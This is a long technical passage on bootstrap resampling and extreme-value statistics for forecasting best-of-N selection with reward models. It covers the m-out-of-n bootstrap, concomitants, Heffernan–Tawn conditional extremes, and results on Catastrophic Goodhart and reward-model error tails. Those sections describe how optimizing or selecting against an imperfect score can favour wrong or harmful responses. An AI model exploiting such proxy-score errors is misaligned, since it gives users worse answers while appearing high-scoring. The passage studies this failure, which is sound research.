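The confidence intervals so far came from formulas for a fitted tail. The *bootstrap*, which Efron introduced in 1979, instead estimates sampling error by reusing the sample. The developer draws 300 scores at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. They compute the forecast from this resample and repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the forecast would vary between real samples of 300.

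Resampling works well for ordinary averages. It also works for the exact best-of-N estimates when N is far below 300, because each is a weighted average over many responses, but it fails for the highest score.

### A lump at the maximum

Each draw misses the highest painkiller score, 2.90, with probability 299/300, so all 300 draws miss it with probability (299/300)^300, or 37%. In the other 63% of resamples, the top score is exactly 2.90.

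| Top score of the resample | 2.90 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.23 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resamples | 63% | 23% | 9% | 5% |

By contrast, if the scores are standard Gaussian, the maximum of a new sample of 300 varies continuously and falls between 2.25 and 3.76 in 95% of samples. A new sample has an even chance of exceeding the original maximum, but a resample never can.

More data does not remove the lump. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof that the lump's share tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. Bickel and Freedman described this kind of failure in 1981, and Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997) explain its cause in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*. The bootstrap distribution depends on the gaps between the few most extreme values, and those gaps stay random however large the sample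 is. The same happens for distributions without an end point.

Bickel and colleagues also simulated the equivalent problem for minimums, using the sample minimum to bound the lowest possible value. Bounds with a nominal coverage of 90% were correct only 75% of the time, whether n was 50, 100 or 400.

A short calculation explains why that figure doesn't change. The 10th percentile of the resampled maximum is the third-highest score, two gaps below the top, so the bootstrap bound lies the same distance above it. Near an end point, the gaps between successive scores and the distance from the top score to the end point are roughly independent and exponential with the same mean. That distance exceeds the sum of two such gaps a quarter of the time.

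### Drawing fewer than n

The usual fix is the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, which draws only m scores per resample instead of n. With n = 300 and m = 30, a resample contains the highest score with probability 9.5%. In theory, m must grow without limit while m/n shrinks to zero. The shrinking ratio sends that probability to zero, and the growing m makes the resamples large enough for their maxima to approach the limiting distribution. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) credits Swanepoel with conditions under which this works for the sample maximum.

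Politis and Romano studied the version without replacement, called *subsampling*. It needs weaker assumptions, because a subsample of 30 different responses is a real sample of 30. For the top score, the developer doesn't need to draw the subsamples, since the exact best-of-30 weights give the probability that each score is the highest in a subsample.

Results for samples of 30 still have to be converted to samples of 300. Dalitz and Lögler (2025) describe how to do this in *moonboot*, a software package for these methods. Suppose 300 scores are uniformly distributed up to an unknown ceiling, and the highest is 0.997.

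1. Draw 30 of the 300 scores without replacement, record the highest, and repeat many times.
2. Subtract 0.997 from each recorded value and multiply by τ₃₀, the scaling factor for samples of 30.
3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.
4. Divide both by τ₃₀₀ and subtract them from 0.997, which gives the upper and lower limits.

The factor τ reflects how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. For uniform scores, the distance to the ceiling is proportional to 1/n, so τₙ = n. If the scores are about evenly spaced, the 2.5th percentile of the subsample maxima is 0.11 below the top score. Multiplying this distance by 30/300 gives 0.011. The 97.5th percentile equals the top score, since a tenth of the subsamples contain it. The interval for the ceiling therefore runs from the top score, 0.997, to 1.008. By the same argument about gaps, such intervals contain the true ceiling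 about 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary bootstrap.

Bickel and colleagues found a clear but incomplete improvement in their simulations, which drew with replacement. The table shows how often the nominal 90% bounds were right.

| n | Ordinary bootstrap | Moderate m | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 78% (m = 30) | 82% |
| 100 | 75% | 82% (m = 40) | 87% |
| 400 | 75% | 86% (m = 80) | not reported |

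They also computed the bound at two values of m and extrapolated to n. That lowered the coverage in every case, because it moved the bound back towards the faulty bound from the ordinary bootstrap.

### Choosing m

The conditions on m describe a limit, so they allow almost any m for a sample of 300. *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008) studies a rule for choosing m from the data and applies it to confidence bounds for extremes. The analyst tries a series of decreasing sizes, each usually three quarters of the last: 300, 225, 169, 127, 95 and so on. At each size, they compute the bootstrap distribution, rescaled by τ. They then pick the size whose distribution differs least from the next one, measured by the largest gap between the two distribution functions. The idea is that a good m lies in a range where its exact value has little effect on the distribution.

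Dalitz and Lögler tested the rule on four estimators, including the maximum of uniform data, with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting. Coverage approached the nominal 95% as n grew, although the chosen m varied considerably from sample to sample. Another rule, which selects the m where the interval's limits are most stable, never reached the nominal coverage. Its m was proportional to n, so the lump never disappeared.

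The scaling factor τ is harder to obtain from data. One method assumes that τ is a power n^β and estimates β from how the variance of the estimate falls as m grows. For the uniform maximum, the true β is 1. With n = 100, Dalitz and Lögler's average estimate of β was 0.68 or 0.96, depending on the subsample sizes used in the fit. Using 0.68 in the example above would make the interval about twice as wide as it should be. Dalitz and Lögler recommend working out τ by other means, such as simulating from a model.

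For scores with a ceiling and a negative tail index ξ, τₙ is usually n^(−ξ). The developer therefore needs a value for ξ before the repaired bootstrap can estimate the error, even at the current sample size.

### Going from 30 to 100,000

The painkiller scores have no known ceiling, so their maximum may not approach any fixed number. The developer can still measure how much the top score of 30 draws varies: in the middle 80% of subsamples it lies between 1.46 and 2.52, a width of 1.06. The stability property of the GEV distribution implies that the width at a larger size N is about 1.06 × (N/30)^ξ.

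| ξ | Width at N = 300 | Width at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.23 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| +0.22 | 1.76 | 6.3 |

All three values of ξ are compatible with the 300 scores. The figure of 1.06 comes from the subsamples, and everything else in the table comes from ξ. The m-out-of-n bootstrap measures variation around a maximum about as large as the one already observed. It provides no information about the tail above 2.90, so it cannot replace a tail estimate when N is 100,000.

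Even with the right ξ, the table shows only how much the top score would vary between runs of best-of-N. It leaves out the error in forecasting the average top score, which is usually the larger problem.

### An average can fail too

The bootstrap works for averages only if the variance is finite. Athreya showed in 1987 that it fails for the mean of a power-law distribution with ξ between 1/2 and 1, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. Bickel and colleagues describe this as essentially the same as its failure for the maximum.

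With such a tail, the largest value in a sample is about as big as the typical error in the whole sum. A resample of 300 omits that value 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, and includes it at least twice 26% of the time. The resampled mean therefore depends heavily on how often that one value appears. In a new sample, the largest value would be different and possibly much larger.

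Smaller resamples also fix this in theory. But Bickel and colleagues report that Hall and Jing found the m-out-of-n bootstrap estimates the error of a mean with infinite variance very poorly in practice. This matters for probability-weighted moments because they start from the average excess over a threshold, which has infinite variance when the tail is very heavy.

### Resampling the tail fit

The developer could instead bootstrap the whole forecast by resampling 300 scores, choosing a new threshold, refitting the tail and computing a new return level. A tail fit uses the top k scores, so it depends less on any one of them as k grows. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, proved that ordinary resamples of size n are enough in this case. Their theorems cover the moment estimator of ξ and the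 high quantiles and tail probabilities calculated from it.

Litvinova and Silvapulle's theorems cover intermediate quantiles, such as the score that serves as the threshold, without requiring resamples smaller than n. Geluk and de Haan (2002), in *On bootstrap sample size in extreme value theory*, had concluded that even these quantiles require smaller resamples. de Haan and Zhou (2024), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, also support the ordinary bootstrap for threshold fits, including those that use probability-weighted moments.

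De Haan and Zhou's approach did not lead to a similar result for probability-weighted moments with block maxima. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024) proves bootstrap consistency for the shape and scale estimates if the bootstrap works for the three averages they depend on. Bootstrapping probability-weighted moments therefore has better theoretical support with a threshold fit than with block maxima.

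These theorems assume a large k, and 30 is not large. The next table shows how the threshold fit to the painkiller scores changes when only the number of times the top score appears is varied.

| Copies of the top score | Share of resamples | ξ | Expected top score at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.29 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.18 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.12 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.09 | 5.1 |

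A single response still moves the forecast by more than two points, so a milder version of the lump survives in the tail fit.

Litvinova and Silvapulle's simulations are the closest test for a sample of this size. They drew samples of 200 and 1,000 from nine distributions, including the Gaussian, and estimated the probability of exceeding a high value. Simple 95% intervals, which run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled estimates, contained the true probability reasonably close to 95% of the time. They usually did better than intervals from the large-sample formula, especially for light tails, and were about as wide. But with n = 200, the highest value tested was one that a single draw has a 1 in 400 chance of exceeding. This extrapolates to only twice the sample size, less than any of the developer's forecasts.

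Litvinova and Silvapulle's conditions also limit the extrapolation, much as those for the formula-based intervals do, and they require the bias from a low threshold to be negligible. Resampling cannot show whether that bias is negligible. With a very large Gaussian sample, nearly every resample would give almost the same biased ξ, so the bootstrap interval would be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

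### A double bootstrap for the threshold

Resampling can also help choose k, the number of top scores in the fit. The ideal k minimises the mean squared error of the estimated ξ, but estimating that error directly would require the true ξ. In *Using a Bootstrap Method to Choose the Sample Fraction in Tail Index*, Danielsson, de Haan and colleagues (2000) showed how to choose k for the Hill estimator without knowing the true ξ.

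They use M₁ and M₂, the two averages from the moment estimator. For an exact power law, M₂ − 2M₁² tends to zero, so its mean square measures its error against a known target. This mean square varies with k in much the same way as the Hill estimator's error.

The method finds k₁, the k that minimises this quantity in resamples of size n₁, and k₂, the k that minimises it in smaller resamples of size n₂ = n₁²/n. Comparing the two shows how the best k changes with sample size. The estimate of the best k for the full sample is k₁²/k₂, multiplied by a correction factor calculated from k₁ and n₁. Danielsson and colleagues try a range of values for n₁ and choose the one with the smallest estimated error.

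With n = 300 and n₁ = 100, the second set of resamples has only 33 scores each. If the best values are k₁ = 12 and k₂ = 6, the formula gives a k of about 10. A k₂ of 4 would give 14 instead, and a k₂ of 8 would give 7. How much of the data the developer uses would therefore depend on small differences between very small resamples.

Danielsson and colleagues tested the method only on samples of 2,000 and 20,000. For 2,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, where ξ is 0.25, the estimates of ξ averaged 0.30. The chosen k averaged 1.13 times the ideal one, but the standard deviation of that ratio was 0.99. With 11 degrees of freedom, where ξ is 0.09, the estimates averaged 0.17.

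The Hill estimator also requires a positive ξ, which the painkiller scores may not have. *A Bootstrap-based Method to Achieve Optimality in Estimating the Extreme-value Index* (Draisma, de Haan and colleagues, 2000) extends the approach to the moment estimator and another estimator, both of which allow ξ to have either sign. The shortage of data is still a problem.

### Simulating from the fitted tail

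The *parametric bootstrap* draws new samples from a fitted distribution instead of from the observed scores. The developer could keep the observed distribution below the threshold of 1.27, replace the part above it with the fitted generalized Pareto tail, simulate 1,000 samples of 300 scores, and refit the tail to each one. The lump disappears because simulated scores can take any value the fitted tail allows, including values above 2.90.

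This follows a general remedy that Bickel and colleagues discuss, resampling from an estimate in the right family of distributions. They note that for extremes the estimate needs a tail of the right order, and it isn't obvious how to get one.

In the painkiller example, the tail fitted with probability-weighted moments ends at 4.31, so no simulated score can be higher. If the scores are really Gaussian, the best of 100,000 exceeds 4.31 about 56% of the time. Some refits will have a positive ξ by chance, so the simulated forecasts can exceed 4.31, but their spread shows how the method would perform if the fitted tail were correct. A developer can repeat the simulation with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.22, which also fit the data, to see how much the spread depends on the assumed ξ.

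### Rare harm and the chosen response

Resampling is least informative about the rate of harm. None of the 300 painkiller responses contains a dangerously high dose, so no resample does. The bootstrap interval for the rate of harm is therefore zero to zero for every m, although the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%.

The plug-in forecast of true reward at N = 100,000 has a similar problem, because it depends only on the top-scoring response. If the four highest-scoring responses all give the right dose, at least 98% of ordinary resamples will forecast a true reward of 1. This makes the forecast look certain, but it is based on only those four responses, and the winner of best-of-100,000 will almost always outscore them.

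## Does the score's tail reveal the chosen response's quality or harm?

Suppose the developer learned that the painkiller scores are exactly Gaussian. The best of 100,000 responses would then score 4.38 on average, and no uncertainty about ξ would remain. The developer still wouldn't know whether that response gives the right dose. That depends on how often responses scoring around 4.4 are right, and none of the 300 sampled responses scored above 2.9. The expected true reward is about 0.95 if 95% of the responses near 4.4 are right, and about 0.05 if 5% are. The distribution of scores is identical in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect forecast of the top score.

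What the forecast lacks is the calibration curve Q(u) near u = 1, which links the score to a second property of the responses.

### Properties attached to the winner

Statisticians call such a second property a *concomitant*. If the third of 300 responses has the highest score, its true reward is the concomitant of the maximum. *The Borel-Cantelli Lemma for Markov Sequences of Events* (2013) traces the idea to papers by David (1973) and Bhattacharya (1974). *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) mentions selection procedures as one use, because people often select on a characteristic that is easier to measure than the one they care about.

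The simplest case is a joint Gaussian distribution of score and true reward, with correlation ρ. If true reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected true reward of the winner = μ + ρσ × (expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean).

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits this result to David and Galambos. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, the chosen response's true reward averages 2.19 standard deviations above the base policy's mean. When ρ is estimated from 300 samples, its standard error is about 0.04, so the forecast has a standard error of only about 0.19 standard deviations.

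That precision comes almost entirely from the Gaussian assumption. Under it, true reward rises with the score along the same straight line at 4.4 as at 1.4, so ordinary responses can be used to predict true reward at the highest scores. Many other joint distributions also have a correlation of 0.5, and in some of them the line bends down above a score of 3.

### Extrapolating the relationship itself

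Heffernan and Tawn proposed a more flexible model in 2004. It assumes a simple relationship between the two variables only when one of them is large. The analyst first converts both to a standard Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, by matching quantiles. Write X for the converted score and Y for the converted harm. As *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) states the assumption, for large X

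Y = a(X) + b(X)·Z,

where the distribution of Z does not depend on X. A common choice is a(X) = αX and b(X) = X^β, with α positive when harm tends to rise with the score and negative when it tends to fall. The analyst fits α and β to the responses above a high threshold, then extrapolates to higher X.

The model is popular partly because it covers two situations that older methods treated separately. In one, the most extreme values of both variables tend to occur together. In the other, the variables are associated, but their extremes coincide less often as the values become more extreme. *Some benefits of standardisation for conditional extremes* (2022) lists applications to river flooding, heatwaves and food chemicals, and *Stochastic Ordering under Conditional Modelling of Extreme Values* (2012) applies the model to signs of liver injury in drug trials.

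Suppose the developer measures harm by the size of the recommended dose. On the Laplace scale, one response in 100,000 scores above ln(50,000), or 10.8. If Z is centred on zero, a typical chosen response at that score has Y = 10.8α. With α = 0.1, about 17% of the base policy's responses recommend a higher dose than this chosen response. The share falls to 2% with α = 0.3 and 0.2% with α = 0.5. With thirty responses above the threshold, the standard error of α would be roughly 0.2, so an estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with all three values.

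The distribution of Z is another weak point. Theorems support the use of the GEV and GPD, but *Model-based inference of conditional extreme value distributions with hydrological applications* (2018) notes that there is no general theory for choosing Z's distribution family. Heffernan and Tawn used the observed residuals, and there would be 30 of them here. The model also needs a continuous measure of harm, so it does not directly apply to a yes-or-no label that is "no" for all 300 responses.

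### What makes a score extreme?

Gui and colleagues assume that the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that the true reward has an upper and a lower limit, as correctness does. The shape of Q(u) near u = 1 then depends on the upper tail of the errors.

The derivation is short when true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct answer with score s has an error of s − 1, and an incorrect answer with the same score has an error of s. If f is the density of the errors and p the share of correct answers in the base policy, Bayes' rule gives

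odds that an answer with score s is correct = [p/(1 − p)] × f(s − 1)/f(s).

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the ratio f(s − 1)/f(s) is exp(s − ½), which grows without limit as s increases. An error of 10 is so much less likely than an error of 9 that an answer scoring 10 is almost certainly correct. For Laplace errors, the ratio is constant for s above 1, because each extra point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor. For power-law errors, the ratio approaches 1 as s increases. An error of 1,000 is almost as likely as one of 999, so a huge score is almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

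The table applies the formula to a base policy that is right 70% of the time. All three kinds of error have standard deviation 1, and the power-law errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% correct | 91% | 94% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 91% | 85% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 91% | 78% |
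| 100 | above 99.99% | 91% | 71% |

At scores of 2 and 3, the three columns differ by at most seven percentage points, a difference that would be hard to detect with 30 top-scoring responses. But in the limit, best-of-N is always right with Gaussian errors, right 91% of the time with Laplace errors, and no better than a random response with power-law errors.

For any bounded true reward R, Gui and colleagues show that the limit is

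E[R·exp(λR)] / E[exp(λR)],

where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error density eventually falls. Gaussian errors have an infinite λ, which gives the highest possible reward. Power-law errors have λ = 0, which gives the base policy's average. Lognormal errors also have λ = 0, although extreme value theory classifies them with the Gaussian as having ξ = 0. So even the exact tail index of the errors would not always settle the matter.

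The formula for the limit also doesn't show how quickly best-of-N approaches it. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage over a random response shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). With ν = 3, a tenfold increase in N roughly halves that advantage.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The idea that the tail of the errors decides the outcome appeared earlier, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). In it, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied models trained to raise an imperfect score while a penalty on KL divergence keeps them close to the base policy. They proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by very rarely producing a response with an enormous score. Its true reward may then be no better than the base policy's. They named this outcome after Goodhart's law, which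 says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also analyzed a simpler selection method, close to best-of-N, that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the base average if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error tail is lighter than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

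To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model. The scores looked approximately Gaussian. The result was less clear for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, where one plot showed a possible heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues took the Gaussian appearance as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but cautioned that the errors are probably not independent of true reward. Without independence, selection can fail even if the errors are exactly Gaussian.

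### When bad responses have noisier scores

Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are Gaussian but more variable at some reward levels than at others, best-of-N converges to the level with the most variable errors as N grows. If the worst responses have the most variable errors, selection eventually does worse than picking at random.

The reason lies in the exponent of the Gaussian density. For responses with true reward r and error standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of the density at score s is roughly

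−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)².

For large s, the squared term dominates, and it depends on r only through σ(r). A better response shifts the curve to the right, which helps only through the smaller second term.

Yano and colleagues describe a two-level version of this, with correct and incorrect answers. Correct scores have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect scores have μw and σw. Whether accuracy improves from one response to two depends on which group has the higher mean, but its limit as N grows depends on which has the wider spread. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls, as described earlier, when incorrect answers have a lower mean but a wider spread. If both differences are reversed, accuracy first falls and then recovers.

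To estimate where incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues approximate each group's top score by its mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives

N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose the correct painkiller answers have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8, and the incorrect ones have mean −0.7 and standard deviation 1.05. This reproduces the developer's main figures, since 70% of all responses are right, 90% of the top tenth are right, and the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation close to 1. The formula gives exp(8), or about 3,000. Numerical integration gives the actual expected true reward:

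| N | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Accuracy peaks around N = 30 and falls below that of a random response before N reaches 100,000. Right and wrong answers become equally likely to be selected near N = one million. The formula gives 3,000, which matches neither that point nor the best N. The square-root approximation overstates Gaussian top scores, and the formula does not account for correct answers being more common. Yano and colleagues call N* a leading-order estimate, not the exact best N, although it agreed well with the best N in their simulations.

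The formula is also very sensitive to the difference between the two spreads. With 210 correct and 90 incorrect responses, the 95% interval for σw − σc runs from about 0.08 to 0.42. Even if the means were known exactly, N* could be anywhere from 17 to about 10^35. So even with all 300 labels and the right family of distributions, the developer couldn't tell whether the decline comes at a practical N.

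Real reward models differ almost as widely. Yano and colleagues report the means and variances of six reward models' scores for Pythia-12B's answers to mathematics problems. One model, RAMO, has variances of 3.7 for correct answers and 6.9 for incorrect ones, with means 1.9 apart, so N* is about 38. Another, from the Allen Institute for AI, has variances of 2.3 and 2.5, with means 1.5 apart, so N* is about 10^117. Across a larger set of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger variance 71% of the time. If the scores were exactly Gaussian, best-of-N would fail in all of those cases once N was large enough.

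### Rare components and the limits of any pool

These models all assume that the same rule applies to every response. Suppose instead that a small share π of responses get their errors from a different source, such as a bug that occasionally gives a response an enormous score.

Gui and colleagues bound the effect by comparing two versions of the reward model, with and without the bug, on the same N responses. With probability (1 − π)^N, the bug affects none of them, and both versions choose the same response. The expected true rewards can therefore differ by at most

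1 − (1 − π)^N ≤ Nπ

times the range of the true reward. Nothing in this argument depends on what the bug does, so the same bound applies to expected harm.

If π is one in 10,000, the bug can change the expected true reward by at most 0.03 at N = 300 and 0.10 at N = 1,000. At N = 100,000, a batch contains about ten affected responses, and the bound is almost 1. If ordinary errors are Gaussian and the bug's errors follow a power law independent of true reward, the affected responses supply nearly all the highest scores as N grows. The expected true reward of best-of-N then returns to the base average, however small π is. Halving π only doubles the N at which the change becomes visible. Rare types of storm cause the same difficulty in flood records.

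Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the pool size because a small enough π goes undetected in a pool of any size and still completely changes the limit.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach a similar result through the *ROC curve*. As the threshold for accepting an answer falls, this curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted. They show that a reward model's ROC curve and the base policy's accuracy together determine best-of-N accuracy at every N. For N = 2 only the total area under the curve matters. For very large N, if the curve starts at the origin, the limit is

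Tp / (Tp + 1 − p),

where T is its slope there. That slope compares how common correct and incorrect answers are among the very highest scores. In the painkiller example, the top 30 include 27 of the 210 right answers and 3 of the 90 wrong ones, so the estimated slope is 3.9 and the limit is 0.9. Changing the order of the top few responses could give a very different slope.

Their theorem is in one way stronger than the result about rare components. For any score whose limiting accuracy is below 1, and any n, two other scores give almost the same accuracy at every N up to n, but one has a limiting accuracy of 0 and the other a limiting accuracy of 1. Each score places a tiny share of answers at the very top, and the limit is 0 if those answers are incorrect and 1 if they are correct.

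Dorner and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to predict performance at large N from performance at small N. The theorem supports this for unrestricted ROC curves, but it doesn't show how often real reward models behave this way. In one of their experiments, several models scored answers to the same grade-school math question. Their accuracies were almost the same up to N = 3 and then diverged. The theory predicted each model's accuracy well, but it used ROC curves estimated from the same 1,000 responses used to measure accuracy, so the experiment did not test extrapolation.

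### Assumptions that restore a forecast

If the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score never makes a correct answer less likely, so the true reward cannot decline as N grows. Independent errors with a log-concave density, such as Gaussian or Laplace errors, guarantee a concave curve. The developer's estimate of 0.9 at N = 30 would then be a lower limit for every larger N, and with a standard error of 0.07, the true reward at N = 100,000 would lie between about 0.76 and 1. Dorner and colleagues show that concavity gives no useful upper limit, because the alternative score that reaches perfect accuracy can also have a concave curve.

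A weaker assumption is that Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot create turning points that Q(u) lacks, so expected true reward also has at most one peak as N grows. If expected true reward is falling at N = 100, it would therefore still be falling at N = 100,000. A rise at N = 100 would be little help in predicting the outcome at larger N, since the peak might come at any point after it.

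A developer can use the formula for the limit if they know the kind of error and are confident that it is independent of true reward. To identify the kind of error, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect responses above each score. A line that keeps getting steeper indicates Gaussian-type errors, a straight line indicates Laplace errors, and a line that flattens out indicates power-law errors. The developer here has only 90 incorrect responses, three of them among the 30 highest scores, which is too few to tell these shapes apart. Thousands of incorrect responses would help, but the plot could still miss a component with a rate of one in a million.

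For harm, the most useful assumption would be that a separate filter reliably ranks answers with dangerous doses last. Testing this would require known dangerous answers, since the 300 responses contain none.

### Tests on simulated and real reward models

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated scores. They ran all 162 combinations of three true-reward distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and reward, with N up to 512. When true reward was uniform between two limits, all 24 combinations with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom showed a statistically supported decline in true reward at large N. None of those with Gaussian or Laplace errors did. A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best N rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at a correlation of 0.95.

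With errors that had 30 degrees of freedom, results kept improving up to N = 512, although in theory they too must eventually return to the base average. An analyst with only those results would have wrongly expected the improvement to continue.

Twelve further cells had Gaussian errors whose size depended on true reward. When the worst responses had the largest errors, four of six cells declined. In one of them, selection became worse than random choice. Another cell that declined had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so the score usually ranked better responses above worse ones.

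The test on real reward models used 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, MATH-500 and GSM8K, all generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question, which gave 16 conditions. Only one condition showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy as N grew. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer statistically supported when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual input format, rather than the missing information, may have caused it.

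A larger test used public data with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. For each of 65 pairings of a reward model with a task (13 reward models, five tasks), Gui and colleagues calculated the *tail excess*, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32. The tail excess was negative for six pairs, all on a set of Python programming problems. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then clearly fell. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 percentage points at N = 32.

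The highest-scoring incorrect programs were longer than other incorrect programs and more often included explanations. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +0.13 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A calibration curve measured on one base policy may therefore be wrong for another.

Finally, they checked whether the tail excess could predict where a cap on N would help. They used half the prompts to calculate the tail excess and choose a cap, and the other half to measure the gain. The next table gives the AUC of three predictors. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a case where the cap helped as riskier than one where it did not, so random ranking would score 0.5.

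| Predictor of a useful cap | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The scores alone did not help, which fits the theory, because one cannot tell from their spread which responses are correct. The small advantage of tail excess over rank accuracy could be due to chance, since only nine of the 130 cases had a useful cap. For the six pairs with negative tails, the caps raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with always using N = 32.

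These predictions were for values of N up to 32, the size of the pool. The four highest-scoring responses are the top eighth of the pool, which matters most when N is about 8, far below any of the developer's values of N.

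## How well have reward forecasts worked on language models?

Much of the error in the developer's forecasts comes from estimating ξ from only 30 scores. Li and colleagues avoid estimating ξ by assuming that the upper tail of a language model's scores is Gaussian, and estimate only its location and scale.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the top tenth

The assumption applies only above a cut-off, which Li and colleagues place at the top 20% of scores. Below it, the distribution can have any shape. They fit the Gaussian to the top 10% to avoid irregularities near the cut-off.

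A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a tenth of its values above μ + 1.28σ. Those values have mean μ + 1.755σ and variance 0.169σ². The method uses these facts in reverse:

1. Calculate the mean and variance of the top tenth of the scores.
2. Divide the variance by 0.169 and take the square root to get σ. Subtract 1.755σ from the mean to get μ.
3. Forecast the expected top score as μ + σ·E(N), where E(N) is the expected top score of N standard Gaussian draws.

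For a fit above any other point z, measured in standard deviations, the two constants are λ and 1 + zλ − λ². Here λ = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is its distribution function.

The 30 highest painkiller scores have mean 1.733 and variance 0.147, which gives σ = 0.933 and μ = 0.096.

| N | Gaussian tail | Threshold fit | Block maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
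| 10,000 | 3.69 | 3.50 | 4.02 |
| 100,000 | 4.19 | 3.77 | 4.69 |

The Gaussian forecasts lie between the other two and are more stable. If the highest score had been 3.3 instead of 2.9, the Gaussian forecast at N = 100,000 would have risen by 0.3, less than half as much as with either of the other methods.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

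√(log N · log(1/δ)/m) + 0.9^N,

where m is the number of pilot samples, here 300. The second term reflects the chance that none of the N draws reaches the top tenth, and is negligible for N in the thousands. The first grows very slowly. Raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 increases it by 29%, whereas the error from an estimated ξ near zero quadruples.

The theorem requires the tail to be exactly Gaussian however far out the forecast goes. The next table gives the root-mean-square errors at N = 100,000 for 300 scores when the tail isn't exactly Gaussian. The Gaussian-tail column is a large-sample approximation, and the last two columns repeat the errors found earlier for the threshold fit and the highest observed score.

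| True distribution | Expected top score | Gaussian-tail fit | Threshold fit | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 4.38 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 12.09 | 3.2 | 9 | 5.9 |

Making the assumption cuts the error by about two thirds when it is right. The assumption is wrong for exponential scores and makes the forecast 2.4 too low even with unlimited data, but it still helps because it avoids the threshold fit's occasional enormous forecasts. It fails badly with a power law. For Pareto scores with ξ = 0.5, a typical sample of 300 would give a forecast of about 30, while the true value is 560.

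### Do real scores have Gaussian tails?

Li and colleagues support the assumption with scores for completions of two partial answers to competition mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, completed each partial answer 5,000 times, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the completions. They tested the fit with a Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted scores with the values the fitted distribution predicts. An R² of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

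| Partial answer | Gaussian fitted to all scores | Gaussian tail fitted to the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| Second | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

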